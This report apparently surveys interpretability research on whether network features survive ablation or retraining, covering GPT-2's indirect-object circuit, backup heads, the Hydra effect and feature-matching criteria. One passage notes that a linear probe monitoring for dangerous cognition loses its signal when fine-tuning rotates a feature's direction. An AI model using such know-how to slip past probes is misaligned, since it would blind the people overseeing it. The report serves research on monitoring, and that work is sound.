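# Whether a neural network feature stays the same feature after the network compensates or is rewired

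## Features, circuits and the kinds of change at issue

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers look for the properties a network represents and for the parts that compute with them. A standard way to test such a finding is to disable the part and see what the network can no longer do. Quite often the network can still do nearly everything it did before, either because another part compensates at once or because a little more training restores the behaviour. A search of the altered network then finds something much like what was there before. The question is when this is the same feature or mechanism, and when it is only a similar one. Few papers ask this explicitly, though many conclusions in the field depend on an answer.

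A well-studied case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given the words "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object. They traced it to 26 of the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another. Three of these heads, which they called name movers, copy "Mary" to the place where the model makes its prediction. To check that they had found all the copying, they switched off all three at once. The model's margin in favor of "Mary" shrank by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little until then now supplied the name. They called eight of these heads backup name movers.

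Something in the model still moves the name after the name movers are removed, but it is less clear whether this is the same function or the same feature. Even the claim that other parts of the model "took over" is disputed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe the backups as dormant parts that become active when the primary ones fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that seven of the ten heads they could test were already working against the name movers' signal in the intact model, so removing the signal reduces this opposition rather than activating dormant backups.

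### Inside the model

GPT-2 small splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The numbers it computes between input and output are its activations. Its weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it computes the activations. GPT-2 is a transformer, like most language models since. In a transformer, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds the result of its computation back in. At the end, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Because layers add to the stream, a researcher can split the final vector into contributions from separate parts of the model and measure how much each one raised the logit for "Mary" relative to the logit for "John".

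Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 12 attention heads. One set of weights in a head determines which positions it reads from (its attention pattern), and another determines what it copies from there into the stream. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Duplicate token heads signal that "John" has occurred before, as do two induction heads that use a different mechanism. Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for subject) pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it. To check that they copy names in general, the team ran the heads' copying weights on a range of names.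 The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the model's confidence in the right answer.

The usual measure on this task is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. In the intact model it averages 3.56, and the right name has the higher logit in 99.3% of examples, although its average probability is only 49%. By the scoring in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model gets about 80% of IOI prompts right. So a report that the behaviour survived an ablation means that it survived by a particular measure, which for IOI is normally a comparison of the two names' logits.

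A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a specified behaviour, and a component is any physical part of the network, such as a neuron, a head or a layer. A component can have more than one job. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. For example, earlier work had found induction heads continuing repeated sequences, but in the IOI circuit other heads use their output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared. A label like "name mover" therefore describes what a head does on one task.

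### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally and uses in its computation, for example that a name has already occurred. The common hypothesis is that the network represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations, and that the activation extends further in that direction when the feature is more strongly present.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, the elements an auxiliary network extracts, and the nodes of a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace this loose usage to a confusion between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal thing that represents, such as a vector, and the content is what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden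 Gate Bridge. Asking whether a feature is the same can be a question about either. Using "feature" for the property and "feature direction" for the vector avoids most of this confusion. It also allows for a case that is important later in this report, in which a network still represents a property but along a different vector.

Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons, with directions that are nearly perpendicular. This idea is called the superposition hypothesis. The slight overlap between directions causes some interference, which a network can tolerate because few features are present at once.

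Superposition is why researchers seldom read features straight off the neurons. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that fires for images of cats and also for images of cars. The most widely used remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list:

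x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … 

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant, each d is a candidate feature direction, and each z is the strength of that feature on the current input. Each z is zero on nearly all inputs. To ablate feature j, a researcher sets zⱼ to zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained separately from the network under study, and its results vary even when that network does not. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that SAEs trained from different random starting points recover the same subspaces (groups of directions) where they do not recover the same individual features.

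A feature that seems to vanish when a network is updated may still be in the network but missing from the SAE trained after the update. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition into features. If they are right, some disputes about whether a feature is the same depend on which decomposition suits the purpose.

### Ablation, pruning and fine-tuning

Ablating a component means replacing its output to see what depends on it. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's average output as a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which uses an average output instead, and averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name an attention head is passing on but preserves the information that it is passing on a name. Resample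 ablation uses the component's output on a different input.

Ahmad and colleagues put all three on one scale, where +1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matched false statement. Changing the 3 to 2 puts the neuron at 0 on the scale and removes the distinction. Changing it to zero puts the neuron at −2, which signals falsity to the rest of the network more strongly than the false statement does. Some of the network's apparent response to losing a component may therefore be a response to a misleading signal.

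None of these ablations changes the network's weights. The researcher overwrites an output for only one forward pass (a single run from input to output), so any compensation must come from mechanisms the network already has. This compensation is called self-repair.

Pruning followed by retraining is different, because the remaining weights adjust to make up for the deleted ones. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes a procedure that sets the largest weights to zero, records their positions in a mask, and applies the mask to both the gradient and the updated weights at every training step. The updated weights need masking too because the optimiser carries momentum from earlier steps, which could otherwise push the deleted weights off zero. Any behaviour that returns must therefore run through other weights. If the mask were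 not applied, retraining might rebuild the old part in place, and a claim that the function has moved would need to rule that out.

Fine-tuning continues training on new data. It need not remove any components, but it may change their weights and therefore what they do. Rewiring, meaning compensation through changed weights, can happen under retraining or fine-tuning but not under ablation alone.

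The difference can be large in practice. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a small single-author study, examines a model that had learned unwanted behaviour from training examples framed as warnings. Clamping four SAE features to zero while the model generated text left the behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the identified features clamped reduced it to 0%. The author attributes the first result to redundant circuits that compensate during the forward pass. This explanation may be right, but features that accompany the behaviour without causing it would also give 88%, and fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour for reasons unrelated to the clamped features.

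### Two senses of "the same"

Numerical identity means being one and the same thing. Qualitative identity means exact resemblance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* gives the example of a poker that is hot at one time and cold at another. It is numerically the same poker, but its qualities differ. Resemblance also comes in degrees. Poodles and Great Danes, for example, are alike in being dogs but differ in many other ways.

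A related distinction is between types, which are kinds, and tokens, which are particular things. C. S. Peirce introduced the terms, and Wetzel (1998), in *Type/token distinction*, repeats his example of the English word "the", a single type that has many tokens on a page. (This sense of "token" is unrelated to a language model's tokens.) Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are three token components, and name moving is one type of function.

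When a researcher ablates the name movers in GPT-2 small, head 9.9 remains numerically the same head, because the ablation only overwrites its output. Head 10.10, one of the backups, is a different head, and no experiment could show otherwise. The same token component therefore no longer does the work, but whether the same type of function survives depends on how narrowly one describes the type. "Raises Mary over John" covers any component that keeps up Mary's margin over John, while "attends to the remaining name and copies it" covers fewer heads, because only four of the eight backups closely resemble name movers.

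By layer 8 the model has already computed that "John" is the repeated name. An ablation in layers 9 and 10 cannot change that earlier computation, so this feature survives regardless of what one decides about the backups.

After fine-tuning, researchers can still identify head 9.9 by its position in the network, and the open question is whether it does what it used to do. A feature has no such fixed position, so researchers need an identity criterion to say that a feature in the updated model is the same as an earlier one. The criterion could be based on the feature's direction, the inputs that activate it, its causes and effects, or its history through training.

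### What depends on the answer

The name movers are the main heads writing the answer in the intact model, even though ablating them causes only a 5% drop. The small drop is a roughly accurate forecast of how deleting them would affect the behaviour, but it understates their role in the intact model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about the opposite result, where ablating a feature destroys a behaviour. The feature was necessary under the conditions of the test, but another feature might compensate on other inputs.

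Monitoring requires a stricter kind of sameness, in which the feature also keeps its direction. Sharkey and colleagues list watching AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. One tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the model's activations. A linear probe is essentially a fixed vector. If an update turns the feature's direction by 60 degrees, a probe along the old direction picks up half the signal, and at 90 degrees it picks up none, even though the model may still represent the property just as clearly.

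A developer who claims to have removed a concept needs to show that no part of the network still represents it. If a probe stops detecting the concept, that shows at most that the network no longer uses the old direction. One standard for comparison is a model retrained without the unwanted material. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compares the features of unlearned models with those of retrained ones. It then removes responses that the retrained models lack and adds those that the unlearned model is missing, to see whether its behaviour moves towards that of the retrained models. Retrained models differ from run to run, so a match or mismatch with any single one is weak evidence.

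## Five criteria for calling two features the same

Researchers who call two features the same may mean that the features lie along the same direction, fire on the same inputs, have the same causes and effects, do the same step of a computation, or belong to one line of descent through training. These criteria can conflict, and when they do, the claim is ambiguous unless the researchers say which one they mean. Researchers adopted most of these criteria as matching rules for studying something else.

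### Location and direction

For components the simplest rule is location, as with head 9.9 before and after fine-tuning. For features, the nearest equivalent is the angle between two feature directions d and e, usually given as its cosine:

cos(d, e) = (d · e) / (|d| |e|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two random vectors with thousands of entries typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

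Direction works best as a criterion inside one network whose weights stay fixed, because all the vectors then share the same coordinates. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of many sizes on the vectors that two models, Gemini and Nemotron, use to summarise texts. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Closeness in direction also seems to matter for behaviour. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), features close to a probe's direction were about equally effective for steering (amplifying a feature to change what the model writes).

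Even inside one network, though, a feature can keep its firing profile exactly and change direction. Suppose a "potatoes" feature is active only when a "food" feature is. Call their strengths z₂ and z₁ and their directions b and a. As Peng and colleagues point out, for any λ of zero or more,

z₁a + z₂b = (z₁ + λz₂)a + z₂(b − λa)

Both sides give the same activation vector, and "potatoes" has strength z₂ on both, but its direction is b on the left and b − λa on the right. If a and b are perpendicular unit vectors and λ is 2, the cosine between the two directions is about 0.45. One SAE could learn the left side and another the right, and the two "potatoes" features would fail to match at 0.7 even though the network is the same.

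A similarity threshold also doesn't follow all the rules of identity. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) counts two output vectors as a match when their cosine exceeds 0.5, so one item can have several matches, which the paper takes as evidence that the other decomposition has split a feature. That's a sensible reading, but one feature can't be identical to two different ones. Two features that match a third also need not match each other. For example, if three directions in a plane lie at 0, 50 and 100 degrees, each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.64 and matches, but the outer two have a cosine of −0.17 and don't.

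### Why directions do not carry over between networks

Suppose one layer produces a vector h, and the next layer reads it through a weight matrix W, so that it receives Wh. Now pick any invertible matrix M. Change the earlier weights so that the first layer produces Mh, and replace W with WM⁻¹. The next layer receives

(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh

which is what it received before. The network gives the same output on every input, but a feature that lay along d now lies along Md. If M rotates d by 90 degrees, the cosine between the old and new directions is 0, and a researcher going by direction alone would report that the feature had gone.

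When M is not a rotation, it also changes the angles between features. The matrix that leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns two perpendicular features into features 45 degrees apart.

Real networks have less freedom than this. Many apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each neuron separately. Rotating the activations just before that step would generally change the computation, though reordering the neurons or rescaling them by positive amounts would not, provided the neighbouring weights change to match. In a transformer's residual stream, the main constraint is normalisation, which depends on a vector's length. Rotations preserve length, so much of the freedom remains.

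Two networks that start training from different random weights need not end up with the same coordinates. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) warns that anyone comparing raw neurons or parameters may mistake a difference in basis for a difference in function. It cites a 2016 finding by Li and colleagues that separately trained image networks shared low-dimensional subspaces but not the individual vectors spanning them.

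To compare directions across networks, a researcher needs an alignment, which is a map M from one network's activations to the other's on the same inputs. The researcher estimates M from data, then compares Md, the mapped direction from the first network, with e, the direction in the second. With fewer inputs than dimensions, a linear map can usually fit perfectly even when the networks are unrelated, so the researcher should check the map on inputs not used to fit it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) counts even successfully recovered directions as identified only up to their order, sign and scale.

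Fine-tuning starts from the old coordinates, so unaligned cosine similarity is less arbitrary after fine-tuning. A high value is good evidence that the direction has not changed, but a low value could mean that the feature has either disappeared or moved to a different direction.

### Firing profile

Firing profiles avoid the problem of coordinates because they compare activations, input by input. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, use the Pearson correlation over 20,000 fixed token positions. If u and v are the two features' activations at position s, and ū and v̄ are their averages, then

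r = Σ(uₛ − ū)(vₛ − v̄) / √[Σ(uₛ − ū)² · Σ(vₛ − v̄)²]

Each feature may have only one partner. The researchers choose the set of pairs with the highest total correlation and reject any pair whose correlation is below 0.5.

This criterion works best for comparing systems that share no coordinates. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) compares single units across four image networks, across three language models, and with neurons in macaque cortex. Units that responded to something closer to a single concept were more likely to have a counterpart in another system. The pattern held for all twelve directed pairs of image networks and was weaker in language models.

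Comparing features by firing and by direction can give different results. When Peng and colleagues repeated their test with a correlation threshold of 0.7 instead of a cosine threshold of 0.7, the share of Gemini features with a match in every larger SAE fell from 72.6% to 59.7%. For Nemotron, it fell only from 69.4% to 66.4%. The size of the gap doesn't mean much because the two thresholds aren't on a common scale, but at least one Gemini feature in eight must have passed the direction test and failed the firing test.

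Two different features can also correlate perfectly. If every recipe in the test set is in French and nothing else is, a "recipe" feature and a "French" feature fire together, and no analysis of those inputs can separate them. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly defines neurons with matching activation patterns as identical only "on the sample". Correlation can also miss a match between two copies of the same feature. In the theoretical model of *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), separately trained networks pack their less isolated features together in different ways. Each copy of such a feature then picks up different interference, which lowers the correlation between the copies.

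Comparing two features' descriptions cannot replace comparing their activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that three features in different layers of the language model Llama 3.1 responded differently to the same text about coffee, even though all three had the description "references to coffee".

### Causal role

A firing profile shows when a feature is active and leaves open what its activity does. Causal role covers both what affects the feature and what the feature affects, and it takes interventions to establish. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measure effects by removing a feature in a given context c:

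Δ(c) = logits without the feature − logits with it

The result has one number for each possible next token. We can naturally extend this to two features by checking whether their values of Δ agree in each matching context.

Effects are most useful as a criterion where activations are hard to interpret. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes features that route attention by changing what a position attends to or how strongly later positions attend to it. Such a feature may have a precise role even if it has no obvious connection to the words that activate it or the words it makes more likely.

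The effects of two features have to be compared in matching contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features across many contexts in the language model Gemma-2-2B, using three kinds of SAE. Of the 10,632 features with enough data to analyse that they had selected for recalling which country a city is in, only 25 shifted the logits in one consistent direction. Features that help with copying shift the logits in different directions because they support whichever word is being copied, such as "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Comparing effects across those two prompts would make a single feature look like two different ones.

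Features with inconsistent effects can still strongly affect accuracy. In a task where the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, removing nine such features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

### Correspondence and use

Many definitions of a feature require both a match with the input and a role in the computation. Williams and colleagues define a feature as a correspondence between something inside the model and an external condition, where the model uses that correspondence to carry out a task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three tests from the philosopher Harding. The activations must carry information about a property. Removing that information must harm the model's performance. Copying activations from an input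 with the property into the model's run on an input without it must make the model more likely to treat the second input as if it had the property.

The first of these tests depends on a feature's firing profile and the other two on its causal role, so a definition of this kind combines two criteria of identity. Under this definition, two features are the same only if they track the same property and the network uses them in the same way. Some researchers use a weaker definition. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery, calls any single dimension of a layer's output vector a feature, whether or not later layers use it.

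A feature can meet one half of the combined definition without the other. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that a system may hold relevant information in an easily readable format and never use it. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a feature's activations untouched, but later layers stop reading them. A probe would detect the property as well as before. The feature has survived if we judge by firing profile but not if we judge by causal role, and under the combined definition the network no longer has that feature at all.

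*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) provides some evidence of how common such gaps are in trained models. It gives each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when the researchers amplify the feature. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models and found that few scored high on both.

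One feature in layer 8 fired on forms of the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score of about 0.000005. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 promoted "hair", with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. A feature that helps to predict "hair" might well fire on the words before it, which would explain the input score of 0, but a researcher who searched for the feature by its activating words could still miss it.

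How often a feature fires is also a poor predictor of its effects. Across 20 SAEs, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.24 between a feature's firing rate and whether it was causally important. In three of the four SAE designs, rarely firing features were more likely to be causally important.

Under the combined definition, two features are not the same if correspondence and use disagree. That verdict alone loses information, because it doesn't distinguish a network that still represents the property but no longer uses it from one that uses something else for the same purpose.

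### Algorithm

On this criterion, two features or components are the same if they do the same step in the same computation, even if different parts carry it out. The idea draws on David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical system that runs the algorithm. To apply the criterion, a researcher writes out the algorithm's steps, assigns each one to a part of the network, and measures how well the predicted intermediate values match the network's activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say explicitly that matching outputs are not enough, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs.

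The criterion works best where someone has already worked out the algorithm. In the IOI circuit, for example, it groups the three name mover heads together.

Its weakness is that the answer depends on how finely one describes the steps. Consider two networks that decide whether a string contains an even number of 1s. One keeps a running count and checks at the end whether the count is even. The other stores a single bit and flips it at every 1. Their middle steps are the same if described as "keep track of the 1s so far" but different if described as "store the count", which is true only of the first network. The researcher therefore has to choose a description before comparing the mechanisms, or almost any two with the same outputs can count as the same.

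### Lineage

The lineage criterion identifies a feature by its history. Stecher and colleagues match features between successive training checkpoints and define a lineage as the longest unbroken chain of matches from a feature's first appearance. They also found that firing profiles settle well before directions do, so a chain of matches based on firing profiles can follow a feature while its direction is still changing.

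A chain is most useful when a feature develops gradually, for example from responding to one word to responding to a whole topic. Each version differs only slightly from the one before it, though the first and last may have little in common.

The same property lets a chain connect features that fire on none of the same tokens. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on 100 of the 20,000 test tokens. At each later checkpoint, it drops the 40 tokens it has fired on longest and gains 40 new ones. Successive profiles correlate at about 0.6, above the 0.5 cut-off. By the fourth checkpoint, the feature fires on none of its original tokens, and its correlation with the first version is about zero. The chain is still unbroken, and it can't show whether the feature grew or the network gradually replaced it.

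### A circuit with two units

A very small circuit is enough to make all five criteria give definite answers. Let the input cue p be either 0 or 1, and let

A = p

B = ReLU(p − A)

output = A + B

When p is 1, A is 1, B is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and the output is 1. When p is 0, A, B and the output are all 0. If we set A to zero, B becomes ReLU(p − 0), which equals p, so the output is the same as before for both values of p. Is B now the same feature that A was?

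A and B are not the same feature by location. They are different units, and in the space of their activations A lies along (1, 0) and B along (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. However, each unit adds its value to the output with the same weight, so a researcher who compared the directions in which they write would call them the same. They are also clearly the same by firing profile, because A used to match p's values of 0 and 1 and B now does, so r = 1.

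The causal roles of A and B match only in part. Their causes match, because switching p on used to switch A on and now switches B on. Their direct effects on the output also match, but showing this requires preventing B from compensating when A is turned off. Suppose p is 1. If a researcher sets A to 0 in the intact circuit, B rises to 1 and the output doesn't change, which makes A look useless. If the researcher also holds B at 0, the output falls from 1 to 0, just as it does when B is set to 0 after A's removal. The difference is that A also suppressed B, while B has no such influence on A.

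If the algorithm is "copy the cue to the output", B now does A's step. If it is "copy the cue, then make up any shortfall", B still makes up the shortfall, and the copying step is gone. B is not the same feature as A under the lineage criterion, because no training took place and B did not develop out of A.

### When the backup reads a different cue

Now suppose the only change is that B reads a second cue, q, so that B = ReLU(q − A). The cues p and q are each 1 on half of all inputs and agree on 95% of them.

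| p | q | Share of inputs | A, intact | B, intact | Output, intact | B, after A's removal | Output, after A's removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After A is removed, B equals q, so B's activation differs from A's old activation in the last two rows. The output changes only in the third row, where p is 1 and q is 0. It stays the same in the fourth row because B was already adding a 1 in the intact circuit. Comparing only the outputs before and after the removal would therefore reveal just one of these two differences.

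| Criterion | B reads p | B reads q |
|---|---|---|
| Location | No | No |
| Direction written to the output | Yes | Yes |
| Firing profile | Yes, r = 1 | Not exactly, r = 0.9 |
| Causal role: causes | Yes | No |
| Causal role: direct effect on the output | Yes | Yes |
| Causal role: all effects | No | No |
| Algorithm: copy p to the output | Yes | No |
| Algorithm: copy, then make up the shortfall | No | No |
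| Lineage | No | No |

Three of the verdicts flip. Whether the firing profile verdict flips depends on the standard. The cues disagree on 5% of inputs, so they fail an exact match, but their correlation of 0.9 would pass both the 0.5 and the 0.7 thresholds. 95% agreement is weaker evidence of a match when features are rarely active. If each cue were on for only 5% of inputs, with the same 95% agreement, q would be off half the time when p was on, and the correlation would drop to 0.47.

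Intervening on the cues reveals the change in causes on every input, including the 95% where the cues agree. When both cues are 1, switching p off while holding q fixed sends A to 0 in the intact circuit. After A is removed, the same intervention leaves B at 1, because B does not read p. Observation alone reveals the change only on inputs where the cues disagree, and a random test set of 20 inputs has a 36% chance of containing none.

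## Compensation when no weight changes

Ablating a component leaves every other component's weights unchanged, yet the output often changes much less than the lost contribution would suggest. Ablation removes a vector from the residual stream, so every later layer in the same forward pass receives a different sum. Later heads then attend to different positions, and later neurons activate more or less strongly, because of the weights they already had. Self-repair refers to the changes among these that push the answer's logit back up.

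### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is the difference it makes to the output while every other component keeps its normal value. Its total effect also includes the responses of later components. In the two-unit circuit, with the cue on, A has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0, because B fully compensates when A is removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the difference between two changes:

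self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, ablating it reduces its direct effect to about zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit then falls by only 0.2, self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.8 instead, self-repair is about −0.3, which suggests that later components depended on the head's output and contribute less to the correct logit without it.

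Gong and colleagues found that ablating all three name mover heads changed the margin by only 0.28, or about 11% of the intact model's 2.57. Wang and colleagues had reported a change of 5% from a margin of 3.56. One team replaced the heads' outputs with zeros and the other used averages, and the different starting margins suggest that their prompts differed too.

Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. If the heads worked independently, the two amounts would be equal. The excess is a sign of compensation, since when only one group is ablated, the other makes up for part of the loss.

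### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

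"The Hydra Effect" reports that, on most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later parts of the network. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, while other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this compensation after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

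A second process occurred in the later MLP layers, which process each position separately. Many of these layers lowered the top token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two processes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance. But at that layer, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the logit less, and very little came from another attention layer contributing more.

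McGrath and colleagues use two small equations to show why this difference matters. Let a component's normal output be u, let x be its actual output, and let the final output be

y = x + f(x, u)

where f is the response of the rest of the network. If f = −x, the network always erases what the component wrote, so y is 0 with or without it. If f is 0 while x = u and jumps to u otherwise, y is always u. Ablating the component leaves y unchanged in both cases, but only in the second does something else supply the missing value.

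Self-repair does not require dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. According to McGrath and colleagues, Wang's team had suggested that backups result from dropout, but the 7-billion-parameter model was trained without any dropout and still repaired itself. Dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training might occasionally break components and so reward robustness, but they did not test this.

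### Copy suppression

Compensation can happen without a replacement, as with the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When the team removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

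On the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", a word already in the prompt, so the same head suppresses it. Ablating the name movers weakens this prediction, so the head suppresses "Mary" less. The logit for "Mary" therefore falls by less than the name movers' direct effect.

To find out how much of the repair this explains, the researchers measured how much each later head contributed to the logit difference before and after the ablation. They then divided each head's gain by the total gain across all later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

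Much of the rest came from the backup heads, which had no large negative effect in the intact model and began to contribute only after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues multiplied the relevant weight matrices and found that when a name mover copies a name, the backups attend to that name less. So the name movers suppress the backups in the intact model, and the ablation removes this suppression.

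It is less clear which signal restrains the backups. The researchers took the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit for "Mary" out of the change they passed to the backups, and most backups still responded much as before. The backups must rely on something else in the name movers' output, so it would be too simple to describe them as heads that detect whether another head has already raised the logit for "Mary".

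### Normalisation and anti-erasure

Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair on general text rather than narrow tasks. They ablated individual attention heads in several models, using a million tokens for the smaller ones, and found self-repair in many later layers. Some self-repair occurred even when they ablated heads in a model's last layer, where no downstream head or neuron could compensate.

The source in those cases is normalisation. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. An important head's output often points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, so ablating the head shortens the stream. Dividing by a smaller number then amplifies everything that remains. If S is the original divisor and S′ the new one, and nothing else downstream changes,

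Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and the stream shrinks until S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, even though no component has changed what it does.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values on individual tokens. The type of ablation also matters. They examined one head in a small model, on the tokens where it had most effect. The normalisation divisor shrank on 90.66% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, and on 100% when they replaced it with zero. Some of the repair that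 researchers see after zero ablation may therefore come from the method itself.

Particular neurons contribute to the reduced suppression that McGrath's team saw in whole MLP layers. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron often restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect, but which neuron did so varied with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

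Repair was also incomplete and inconsistent. On average, ablating a head still lowered the correct logit a little. From one token to the next, ablating the same head might trigger almost no repair, or so much that the model did better without it. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relationship to how much ablating them lowered the correct logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

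### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues disagree, arguing that one rule explains much of this variety. They say earlier studies missed it because an ablation compares only two conditions, which is too few to distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the signal it receives.

Their dose scale, on which +1 is a component's normal value and 0 removes the distinction between matched prompts with opposite answers, allows intermediate conditions. If the component's values on the two prompts are a and a′, setting it to v on the first gives a dose of

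λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

In their main experiment, they asked four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether a statement was true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then selected directions, including single neurons and parts of attention heads, that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". Of these, 81 were downstream of the core and so could respond to it.

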